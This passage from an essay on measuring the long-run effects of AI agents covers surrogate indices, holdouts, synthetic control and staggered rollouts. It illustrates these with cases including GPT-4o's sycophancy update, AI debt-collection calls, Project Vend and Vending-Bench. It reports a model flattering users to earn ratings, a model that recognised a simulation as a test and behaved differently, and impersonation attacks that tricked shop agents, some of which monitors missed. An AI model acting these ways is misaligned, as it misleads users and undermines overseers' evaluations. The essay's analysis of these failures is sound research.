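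Even without a reversal, the size of an effect can change a lot. Workshop participants said that when a social media company changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the rest of the gap keeps halving every month, the effect after two weeks is only

1 − 2^(−1/2) ≈ 29%

of what it will become.

### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them. The analyst takes older data that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome, and fits a model that predicts one from the other. She then applies the model to everyone in the new test, where only the early measurements exist yet, and compares the average prediction in the two groups. If the model is linear, the estimated long-run effect is

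β₁ × (effect on S₁) + β₂ × (effect on S₂) + …,

where S₁ and S₂ are the early measurements and each β is a coefficient from the older data.

The method rests on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: the new test has no hidden confounding, which random assignment ensures.
- Surrogacy: among customers with the same early measurements and the same background, knowing which agent served them says nothing more about the late outcome.
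- Comparability: the early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in the older data and in the new test.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a company's old records, 80% of customers who were satisfied after a month renewed at the end of the year, compared with 60% of the others. A candidate agent raises the share of satisfied customers from 50% to 70% by granting credits freely. Some of its satisfied customers come to expect credits and leave when the credits stop.

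| | Satisfied after a month | Satisfied customers who renew | Other customers who renew | All who renew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Candidate, predicted | 70% | 80% | 60% | 74% |
| Candidate, actual | 70% | 70% | 60% | 67% |

The index predicts a gain of 4 points, but the company loses 3, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The analyst could not have detected this from the data available after a month, because the old records don't include the candidate and the new test doesn't yet include renewals. Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy has no testable implications in such data. The analyst could add the number of credits as another surrogate, but that helps only if the incumbent granted enough credits for the old records to show what happens afterward.

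The prediction can also fail if satisfaction and renewal share a hidden cause. Suppose half the customers are loyal. Of these, 80% are satisfied and 90% renew, while among the rest 20% are satisfied and 50% renew, and satisfaction has no effect on renewal in either group. In the old records, 82% of satisfied customers renew and 58% of the others do. An agent that raises the share of satisfied customers by 20 points would therefore be predicted to raise the renewal rate by almost 5 points, when it doesn't raise it at all. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden causes can break surrogacy even when the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early measurements.

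Agents pose a further difficulty, which Sigerson and colleagues list among the open problems. The classical method suits a treatment given once, such as a training course. A new agent keeps dealing with customers after the first month, so its later conduct can affect renewals in ways that no first-month measurement captures.

### Checking an index against what happened

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California, where they knew the results for nine years. They treated one site, Riverside, as a new test with an unknown long-run outcome. They used the other three sites as the older data and hid the record of who had received training. An index built from the first six quarters of results gave estimates close to the true nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the real outcomes.

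*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in a business, where the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue once it had more than a month of data. In an experiment with advertising on the internet radio service Pandora, however, analysts who tried to infer long-run effects from ordinary records were often wrong, sometimes about whether an effect was positive or negative.

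The small standard errors can mislead because they account only for chance, not for the possibility that the assumptions are false. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer surrogates learned from past experiments that ran long enough to show the late outcome. This requires at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates in the index, and few companies have that many. Noise can also make satisfaction look like a good predictor across many experiments. If one group happens to contain more loyal customers, it will show both higher satisfaction and more renewals even when the agents are identical. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment in half and measuring the effect on satisfaction in one half and on renewals in the other.

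Workshop participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the outcome itself. A streaming service can use viewing in the first two weeks to predict later viewing. A company whose contracts renew once a year has no early renewals to measure, so it relies more on a surrogate index and has more reason to run at least a few long tests.

### Holdout groups and learned behaviour

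The direct solution is to keep some customers on the old treatment. *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* describes how platforms such as Facebook keep a holdout group out of all their experiments to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period. A support company could leave a random 1,000 of its 100,000 customers with the incumbent for a year. If 80% of customers normally stay, the standard error of the difference in retention would be about 1.3 percentage points, and the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 3.5 points.

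A holdout becomes harder to interpret if the company updates the candidate every month. It then compares the incumbent with a series of agents, and the company can't tell from a year-end loss which update caused it. If a provider withdraws the incumbent's model, the holdout ends even if the company isn't ready.

A holdout also can't separate an agent's immediate effect from the effect of what customers have learned. Google developed a way to separate the two in search advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) studies "ads blindness" and "sightedness", which are changes in how inclined users are to interact with ads. One group of users sees a new ad policy continuously. A second group sees the same policy, but the experimenters keep replacing its members. On any given day both groups see the same kinds of ads, so a difference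 in clicks must come from the first group's longer exposure.

The paper *Focus on the Long-Term* found that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before. The researchers used this relationship to predict long-run effects from short-run measurements. Showing more ads brings in more money at first, but the average ad gets worse and users learn to ignore ads. According to the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), Google responded by halving the amount of advertising on mobile devices.

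The same design would work for credits. Suppose customers ask for a credit in 10% of contacts with the incumbent, in 12% if they have just been switched to the candidate, and in 21% if they have had the candidate for six months. The immediate effect is 2 points and the learned effect is 9. But the candidate has also spent six months taking notes on the long-term group, so the 9 points combine what customers learned with what the agent learned. Giving the agent an empty memory for some of those customers would help separate the two. The long-term group also excludes customers who left during the six months, and those who stayed may be the ones who got credits.

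Redrawing the group is also a bigger problem with agents than with ads. If the tester draws a new 1% of customers every week, about 41% will have met the candidate within a year, and some may remember it. She can limit this exposure by drawing fresh groups only when she wants to measure the effect, such as after six and twelve months.

Google found that effects in its ad experiments followed a simple curve that rises steeply and then levels off, which suggests that early measurements can be used to calculate the long-run effect. If the learned effect is 4 points after one month and 6 after two, and each month's increase is half the previous one, the effect levels off at 8. But if chance makes the second measurement 7 instead of 6, each increase appears to be three quarters of the previous one, and the same calculation gives 16. Some curves also take longer to level off. Google saw learned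 effects still growing after many weeks, and in Pandora's multi-year experiment, published in 2025, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The update had passed the company's tests, but the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

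OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence available before the launch. Offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In small A/B tests, which track measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the offline and A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

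The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the problem was obvious within two days of the full release and didn't take months to develop. A longer A/B test with the same measures might have looked just as good, since OpenAI was measuring the wrong things as well as measuring too early.

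The A/B tests were also not independent of the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the tests judged the result by the same kind of rating. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Good ratings may have indicated helpful answers before the update, but a model trained to earn them can find other ways to get them. This breaks the comparability assumption, since the old link between ratings and later benefit need not hold for the new model. A support company that trains an agent on satisfaction scores should use a different measure to predict renewals.

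OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, better A/B tests, more weight for hands-on testing and, in some cases, an opt-in trial phase before release. These changes should catch a similar failure sooner, but they don't measure how a milder form of flattery affects someone over a year.

### Debt collectors that borrowers remember

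*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in China that followed people for a year after a few days of contact with an AI. The experiment involved an online lender that telephones customers who miss a payment. Each month the lender took a random 10% of newly overdue debts with more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal outstanding. For half of them, AI callers made the calls until humans took over on the sixth day. Humans made all the calls for the other half.

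The table shows how much less the lender had collected from the AI group, as a share of the original overdue amount and adjusted for the timing of payments.

| Days overdue | Shortfall in the AI group |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 percentage points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |

Human callers recovered most of the difference quickly, but the last 0.8 points barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had spoken to the AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments. A test that stopped on day 5 would have overstated the lasting loss on the first payment about fifteenfold and missed the effect on later payments.

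Choi and colleagues suspect that a promise to a machine feels less binding than one to a person. On the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was an AI. But humans also made nearly one more call a day, so the two groups differed in more than whether the caller was human. When borrowers were first called by an inexperienced person, or on a weekend, the shortfall disappeared within days, which makes it less likely that any weak start would have had the same lasting effect as an AI caller.

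The lender upgraded its AI during the study, and the biggest improvement, between August and October 2021, added 3 points to collections by day 5. The borrowers still in debt on day 6 were then harder to persuade, and human callers collected 3 points less from them. Total collections hardly changed, so anyone using day-5 collections as a surrogate would have wrongly concluded that the upgrade raised the total.

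These callers are far weaker than current voice agents, so the 12 points are a poor estimate of what a lender would lose today. The study is still useful because it shows that five days of contact can affect people's payments for a year, and that a company can detect this if it randomises once and keeps the records.

### Trials that follow people for weeks

Researchers have also begun to follow people who use conversational AI repeatedly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) compared text and voice versions of ChatGPT. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) varied how strongly a model was steered to befriend its users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) compared sycophantic,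 neutral and challenging AI advisers with no AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 | Four weeks | 39% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks | 89% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Three weeks | 84% with AI, 90% without |
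| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | Two weeks, with a survey two weeks later | 86% of those who stopped, 74% of the comparison group |

The trial by Fang and colleagues gives the weakest evidence about long-run effects. Participants became slightly less lonely on average but also socialised less. Everyone had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one, and the season could explain both changes. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. The researchers also excluded people who skipped sessions, which accounts for some of the missing 61% and leaves a group unusually willing to talk to a chatbot every day.

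In Kirk and colleagues' study, a one-day test would have overstated how much more engaging people find friendly models than distant ones over time. People rated the friendly models 11 points higher on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose faster with the friendly models, although part of that rise came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. Four weeks with a friendly model also increased people's wish for AI companionship, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The friendly models brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. Whether the model could see earlier conversations made little difference to most results, so memory alone may change people less in a month than a model's friendliness does.

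Sycophancy had small effects on how people saw their friends and families. After three weeks in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic model after trying it and two others. As with GPT-4o, the version people preferred was not the best for them on every measure.

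Zhao and colleagues reversed the usual design by taking AI away, which makes it possible to study long-term users. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after people were free to use AI again. The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, as one would expect if it builds up over time, but the researchers could not randomise how long people had been users.

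The payments probably caused the unequal dropout in that trial, since people who gave up AI for two weeks could earn $80 for complying and the others $5.71. Dropout could explain the whole initial difference in loneliness only if the extra people who finished improved by about three quarters of a standard deviation more than everyone else, which seems unlikely. It is harder to rule out that people reported feeling better because they knew they were giving up AI and expected it to help.

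A month of data can show that an effect exists and which way it is moving, but not where it will settle. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly models' lead shrank by about 0.36 points per conversation, and the data fit two different long-run outcomes. If the decline continued at that rate, the distant models would overtake the friendly ones after 11 more conversations, or just over two weeks. If it levelled off instead, the friendly models would stay ahead permanently. Like a small limited release, such a trial will also miss most harms that are rare or slow to appear.

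Longer trials of this kind would lose many of their participants. If 11% dropped out every month, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, only a quarter would remain after a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study without random assignment, surveyed 1,182 users of companion chatbots but reached only 37% of them for a follow-up. A trial that pays people to keep talking to an agent also can't measure whether they would have left without the payment. A company can avoid both problems when the outcome is renewal, since its billing records cover every customer, including those who ignore surveys. But it has to keep a random group of customers on the existing agent until their renewals come due.

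## Judging a deployment that was never randomised

Many companies never set such a group aside. A company may give an agent its only shop, or replace the agent for every customer on the same day, and ask months later whether that was a good decision. Write Y₁(t) for what the shop earns in month t with the agent, and Y₀(t) for what it would have earned without it. The effect is

Y₁(t) − Y₀(t),

and the company's accounts contain only the first term.

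The analyst first has to decide what "without it" means. If people ran the shop before, they would probably have carried on. If the company opened the shop for the agent, the alternative could be a human manager, an older model or no shop at all, and each gives a different effect. She then has to estimate the profit under that alternative from the shop's own past, other shops, or both. This assumes that the earlier pattern would have continued and that nothing else affecting profit changed when the agent was introduced. The data can make these assumptions more or less plausible but can't confirm them.

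### The shop's own past

An interrupted time series uses only the shop's own records. The analyst collects the same measurement every week, fits a trend to the weeks before the agent took over, extends that trend, and compares it with what happened. The usual formula is

Y(t) = a + b × t + c × D(t) + d × (t − T) × D(t) + noise,

where T is the week of the takeover and D(t) is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The immediate jump is c, and d is the change in the weekly trend.

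Suppose weekly profit starts at $500 and rises by $10 a week. An agent takes over after week 20 and adds $50 to each week's profit. Average weekly profit is $250 higher in weeks 21 to 40 than in weeks 1 to 20, but $200 of that comes from the existing trend. The formula recovers the agent's $50, provided the trend would have continued without the agent.

The main weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that it can't separate the agent's effect from that of anything else that changes at the takeover. In *On Running a Real Business*, an AI agent that manages a shop reports growing revenue after 13 days, but acknowledges that some customers come out of curiosity about the AI. If the data ended there, an evaluator would mistake the effect of curiosity for good management. Companies also tend to replace an agent after a bad month. If the complaint rate averages 10% and varies by chance, it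 will probably fall after a month at 14%, even if the new agent is identical to the old one.

A single shop's past is also a noisy guide. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, used sales records from 99 real vending machines to build a simulator. For comparison, they also predicted each machine's weekly sales from its average over the previous four weeks. Over eight weeks and 67 machines, the errors added up to 56% of actual sales. An agent that raised one machine's sales by 20% could easily go unnoticed for weeks. Sales on neighbouring days are also related, with a correlation of 0.21 after removing weekday patterns. By the usual approximation, 60 days are then worth only

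60 × (1 − 0.21)/(1 + 0.21) ≈ 39

independent ones.

### A weighted mix of other shops

Synthetic control uses other shops to account for seasons and other shared changes. The analyst looks for a weighted mix of shops without the agent that matches the agent's shop before the takeover. The weights can't be negative and have to add up to 1. She chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (profit of the agent's shop − Σ wⱼ × profit of shop j)²

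over the months before the takeover, and keeps them fixed afterwards. The later gap between the shop and its mix is the estimated effect.

In this invented example, profits are in thousands of dollars and the agent takes over at the start of month 4.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's shop | 14 | 16 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| Shop A | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
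| Shop B | 20 | 22 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
| Shop C | 16 | 17 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B | 14 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 18 |

The mix of 60% A and 40% B matches the first three months exactly, so C gets no weight. The before-and-after estimate of the agent's effect is $4,500 a month ($19,500 − $15,000). The synthetic control estimate is only $2,000, because it subtracts the rise in the mix over the same period.

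To check whether a gap of this size could be chance, the analyst runs placebo tests, pretending that each of the other shops got the agent in month 4. The best mix for C is half A and half B. It differs from C by up to $1,000 in the early months, then by $2,000 and $3,000. C never had the agent, yet it shows an average "effect" of $2,500, which is larger than the real shop's. C's mix fitted less well in the early months, but the result is still a good reason not to credit the agent with the $2,000.

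The placebo tests for A and B don't work, because no weighted average of the other shops can match the smallest or the largest shop. Even with perfect matches, four shops would be too few. If the agent had no effect and every shop was equally likely to have the largest gap, the agent's shop would have it one time in four. To reduce that to one in 20, the analyst needs 19 other shops. She also needs far more than three early months, since a few weights can match a few numbers by luck.

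Synthetic control fails if the agent affects the comparison shops. Suppose the agent's shop took $1,000 a month in profit from shop A. The mix is then $600 too low, so the agent's shop really gained $1,400 and the company gained only $400. The method also fails if something else affects only the agent's shop, such as a new office opening next door.

### Rolling out team by team

A company with several support teams often gives them an agent on different dates. The analyst can then compare the change in a team that has just received it with the change over the same period in a team that hasn't:

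(early team after − early team before) − (late team after − late team before).

A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the change in teams without the agent from the change in teams that received it. This removes fixed differences between the two groups and any change that affects both equally. It fails if the groups were already changing at different rates, for instance because managers gave the agent first to the teams that were improving fastest. Choosing the order at random would solve that problem.

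A less obvious failure occurs when the agent's effect grows with time. In the invented figures below, the agent raises the share of solved cases by 1 point in its first month with a team and by 4 points in its second, and nothing else changes.

| Gain in solved cases | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team, agent from month 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Late team, agent from month 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

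In month 2, the early team gains 1 point relative to the late one, which is correct. In month 3, the late team gains 1 point while the early team gains another 3, so comparing the late team with the early one gives −2. A standard regression with a fixed level for each team and each month averages the two results and gives −0.5, although the agent helped both teams throughout.

The analyst should therefore compare teams only with others that don't yet have the agent. This leaves no valid comparison in month 3, so the company has to keep at least one team without the agent until the effect has had time to grow. If the teams share the agent's memory, the late team receives an agent that has already learned from the early team, so its first month isn't the same treatment as the early team's.

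### Switching one customer back and forth

Doctors sometimes test a drug on a single patient by alternating it with a placebo. This works when the condition is stable and the drug acts and wears off quickly. If the symptoms return whenever the drug stops, the drug was probably helping.

The same design can understate permanent harm in a business with one large customer. Suppose satisfaction is 70 with the incumbent, then the candidate breaks a promise and satisfaction falls to 60 and stays there. Alternating the agents gives 70, 60, 60, 60. The candidate averages 60 and the incumbent 65, so the measured loss is 5 points instead of 10. The analyst may even conclude that the candidate did no harm, because satisfaction didn't recover when it left, and recovery is what counts as evidence of harm in a single-patient trial.

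More switches make this worse, since every later period with the incumbent also starts at 60. Randomising the order doesn't help, because one customer has only one first period. Switchback tests across many customers at least average over different histories.

### Project Vend

The best-known live deployment of this kind is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month at a loss. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, restocked the shelves. The agent turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discount codes to almost anyone who pressed for them. After a customer questioned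 the discounts, it said it would end them, but it resumed them within days.

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, but much more than the model had changed by then.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Tools | Notes, email, web search | Also customer records, purchase costs, a browser and payment links |
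| Procedure | Often quoted a price without research | Had to check prices and delivery times first |
| Agents | One | A shopkeeper, a "CEO" and a maker of custom goods |
| Places | One shop | Two machines in San Francisco, others in New York and London |
| Customers | New to the shop and keen to haggle | Growing tired of haggling |

Each of these six changes could have been made or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible versions of the business. Anthropic saw only a few of them, one after another, and says the phases were not cleanly separated. The improvement combines the effects of all six changes and their interactions. Newer models may well account for much of it, but this comparison can't show how much.

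Anthropic thinks that forcing the shopkeeper agent to follow procedures was among the most useful changes. It is less sure about the CEO, another AI agent that supervised the shopkeeper, and suspects that the business made money despite the CEO. Counting only discounts would have made the CEO look like a success, because they fell by about 80% after it was introduced. The number of free items also halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

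The change in the customers is the hardest to separate from the others, because the shop itself caused it. Customers had spent months trying to trick the agent, and the novelty wore off. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both set-ups in their newsroom. Futurism reports that an agent there, starting with $1,000 and its own AI CEO, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The shop's success in Anthropic's office may therefore have depended partly on customers having stopped trying to trick the agent, though reporters looking for a story are an unusually hard test.

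Human help also varied. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular intervention by staff. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, less than a year later, co-founder Lukas Petersson said he didn't think humans could do much better with the original office machine. His claim may be true, but it is a guess about Y₀ because no human ran the same machine for the same customers.

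Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) reports that the company's shop in the city loses money but has contented employees. According to an account quoted by Willison (2026), the agent at its Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. These outcomes can't show whether the agents have improved since the vending machines, because a café is harder to run than a vending machine.

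### The AI Village

The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, has similar problems on a larger scale. Several agents from different developers each have their own computer, share a group chat, and pursue a common goal in public. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000. Sage has since set many other goals and replaced older models with newer ones.

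If the newer agents do well at organising an event, nobody can compare that directly with the older agents' fundraising. The shared chat also creates interference, because one agent can finish a task using a document that another wrote. In the early months, viewers could write to the agents, so the results from that period include the effects of help or distraction from the public. The Village is still useful for studying how agents behave together over many weeks, and its public record lets others check what happened.

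### The same business, run many times

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), Andon Labs' simulated counterpart of the shop, shows how much a single run can mislead. The original version gave each model $500 and a vending machine, and ran it five times from the same start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476. In its shortest run, it thought orders had arrived when they hadn't, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. The owner of a live shop would have seen only one of these five runs.

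Repeated runs make small differences easier to judge. Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182, with a margin of ±$2,094, on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which extends the simulation to a full year. The newer Opus 5.5 averages $9,235 over six runs in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The $1,947 drop is smaller than the margin for Opus 5 alone, so it is weak evidence that the newer model is worse at this task. A shop owner who switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and saw profits fall by the same amount would have no margin to compare it with.

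A simulation can also supply the missing Y₀. Shi and colleagues let five language-model agents each manage the same simulated network of 20 vending machines for 180 days, then gave the network to a simple program with fixed stock-control rules. Four of the five agents did worse than the program.

But the answer is only as good as the simulated customers. In AutoVend, total sales came within 0.7% of the real figure on weeks that the researchers had held back, but they had to assume how customers respond to prices and didn't validate those assumptions. An agent that wins by pricing cleverly may therefore have a strategy that works only in the simulator. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times the $15,515 average of GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September 2026. That gap is hard to reconcile with Petersson's view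 of the office machine, unless the two businesses reward quite different skills.

Models can also recognise a published simulation. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 新智元, relays an Andon Labs report that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test and recalled details from the paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. Treating the simulation as a test may have contributed to the low rank, in which case the score is weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

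Some live businesses are cheap enough to start several at once. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real online businesses, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 to $254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 to $503 | 11 |
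| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 to $311 | 1 |

If each model had run only one business, drawn at random from its five, Gemini would have beaten Claude in 7 of the 25 possible pairings. The average also doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and so losing little; it sold nothing. 77 hours is also too short to learn whether customers come back.

### What one history can establish

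A single live deployment can prove that a failure is possible and, if someone kept records, show how it unfolded and which safeguards missed it. In one case from Andon Labs, people copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only users' names, so it couldn't tell the copy from the original. The sale went no further because a person still had to approve every purchase. Andon Labs learned from this one incident what to repair and which safeguard to keep.

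Another case shows why the kind of safeguard matters. An agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 after a customer corrected its arithmetic in his own favour. Andon Labs had monitoring agents that read short stretches of messages as they arrived, and a second check that read longer stretches afterwards. It says the monitoring agents often lack the context to tell whether an agent's statements are true. A false claim about an order from last week can look normal in today's messages.

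Memory failures can also have serious effects on people. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the agent running Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and needed a reminder. This shows that an agent can lose track of its own rules while making decisions about someone's job, but not how often that happens.

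One failure in one deployment is consistent with any failure rate from about 2.5% to 100%, using a 95% interval. Even that range is too generous, because people write about deployments in which something strange happened. If 100 companies each ran a shop with a 3% chance of a bizarre episode, the chance of at least one such story would be

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

In the strangest episode at Anthropic's own shop, the agent claimed for a day to be a person in a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this and is suitably careful not to generalise from it.

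Counting failures within one deployment gives a rate for that shop only. To estimate the rate for another shop, a tester needs more shops or a simulation. Vending-Bench 2 is a simulation whose dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands are based on problems in the live deployments, so testers can measure how agents handle them over repeated runs.

### Records that allow a later comparison

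A company that can't randomise can still make a later comparison much easier. It should start measuring profit, complaints and solved cases months before the agent arrives, and collect the same figures from similar shops or teams that won't get it, because it can't recover figures it never recorded.

The team running the deployment should keep a dated list, from the first day, of every change to the model, prompt, tools and permissions, and of every time a person stepped in. For each failure, the team also needs the number of similar requests that went well, because it can't calculate a failure rate from failures alone. If the team saves the agent's memory before each change, a tester can later compare the old and new versions by running them on separate copies of that memory.

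The company should also avoid changing every machine at once. If each city's agent has its own memory, Anthropic could stagger the next upgrade, for example by giving a new supervisor to London first, to New York two months later, and to San Francisco after that. Three cities are too few for a precise estimate, but if profits rise in each city just after its change and not before, coincidence is a much less likely explanation.
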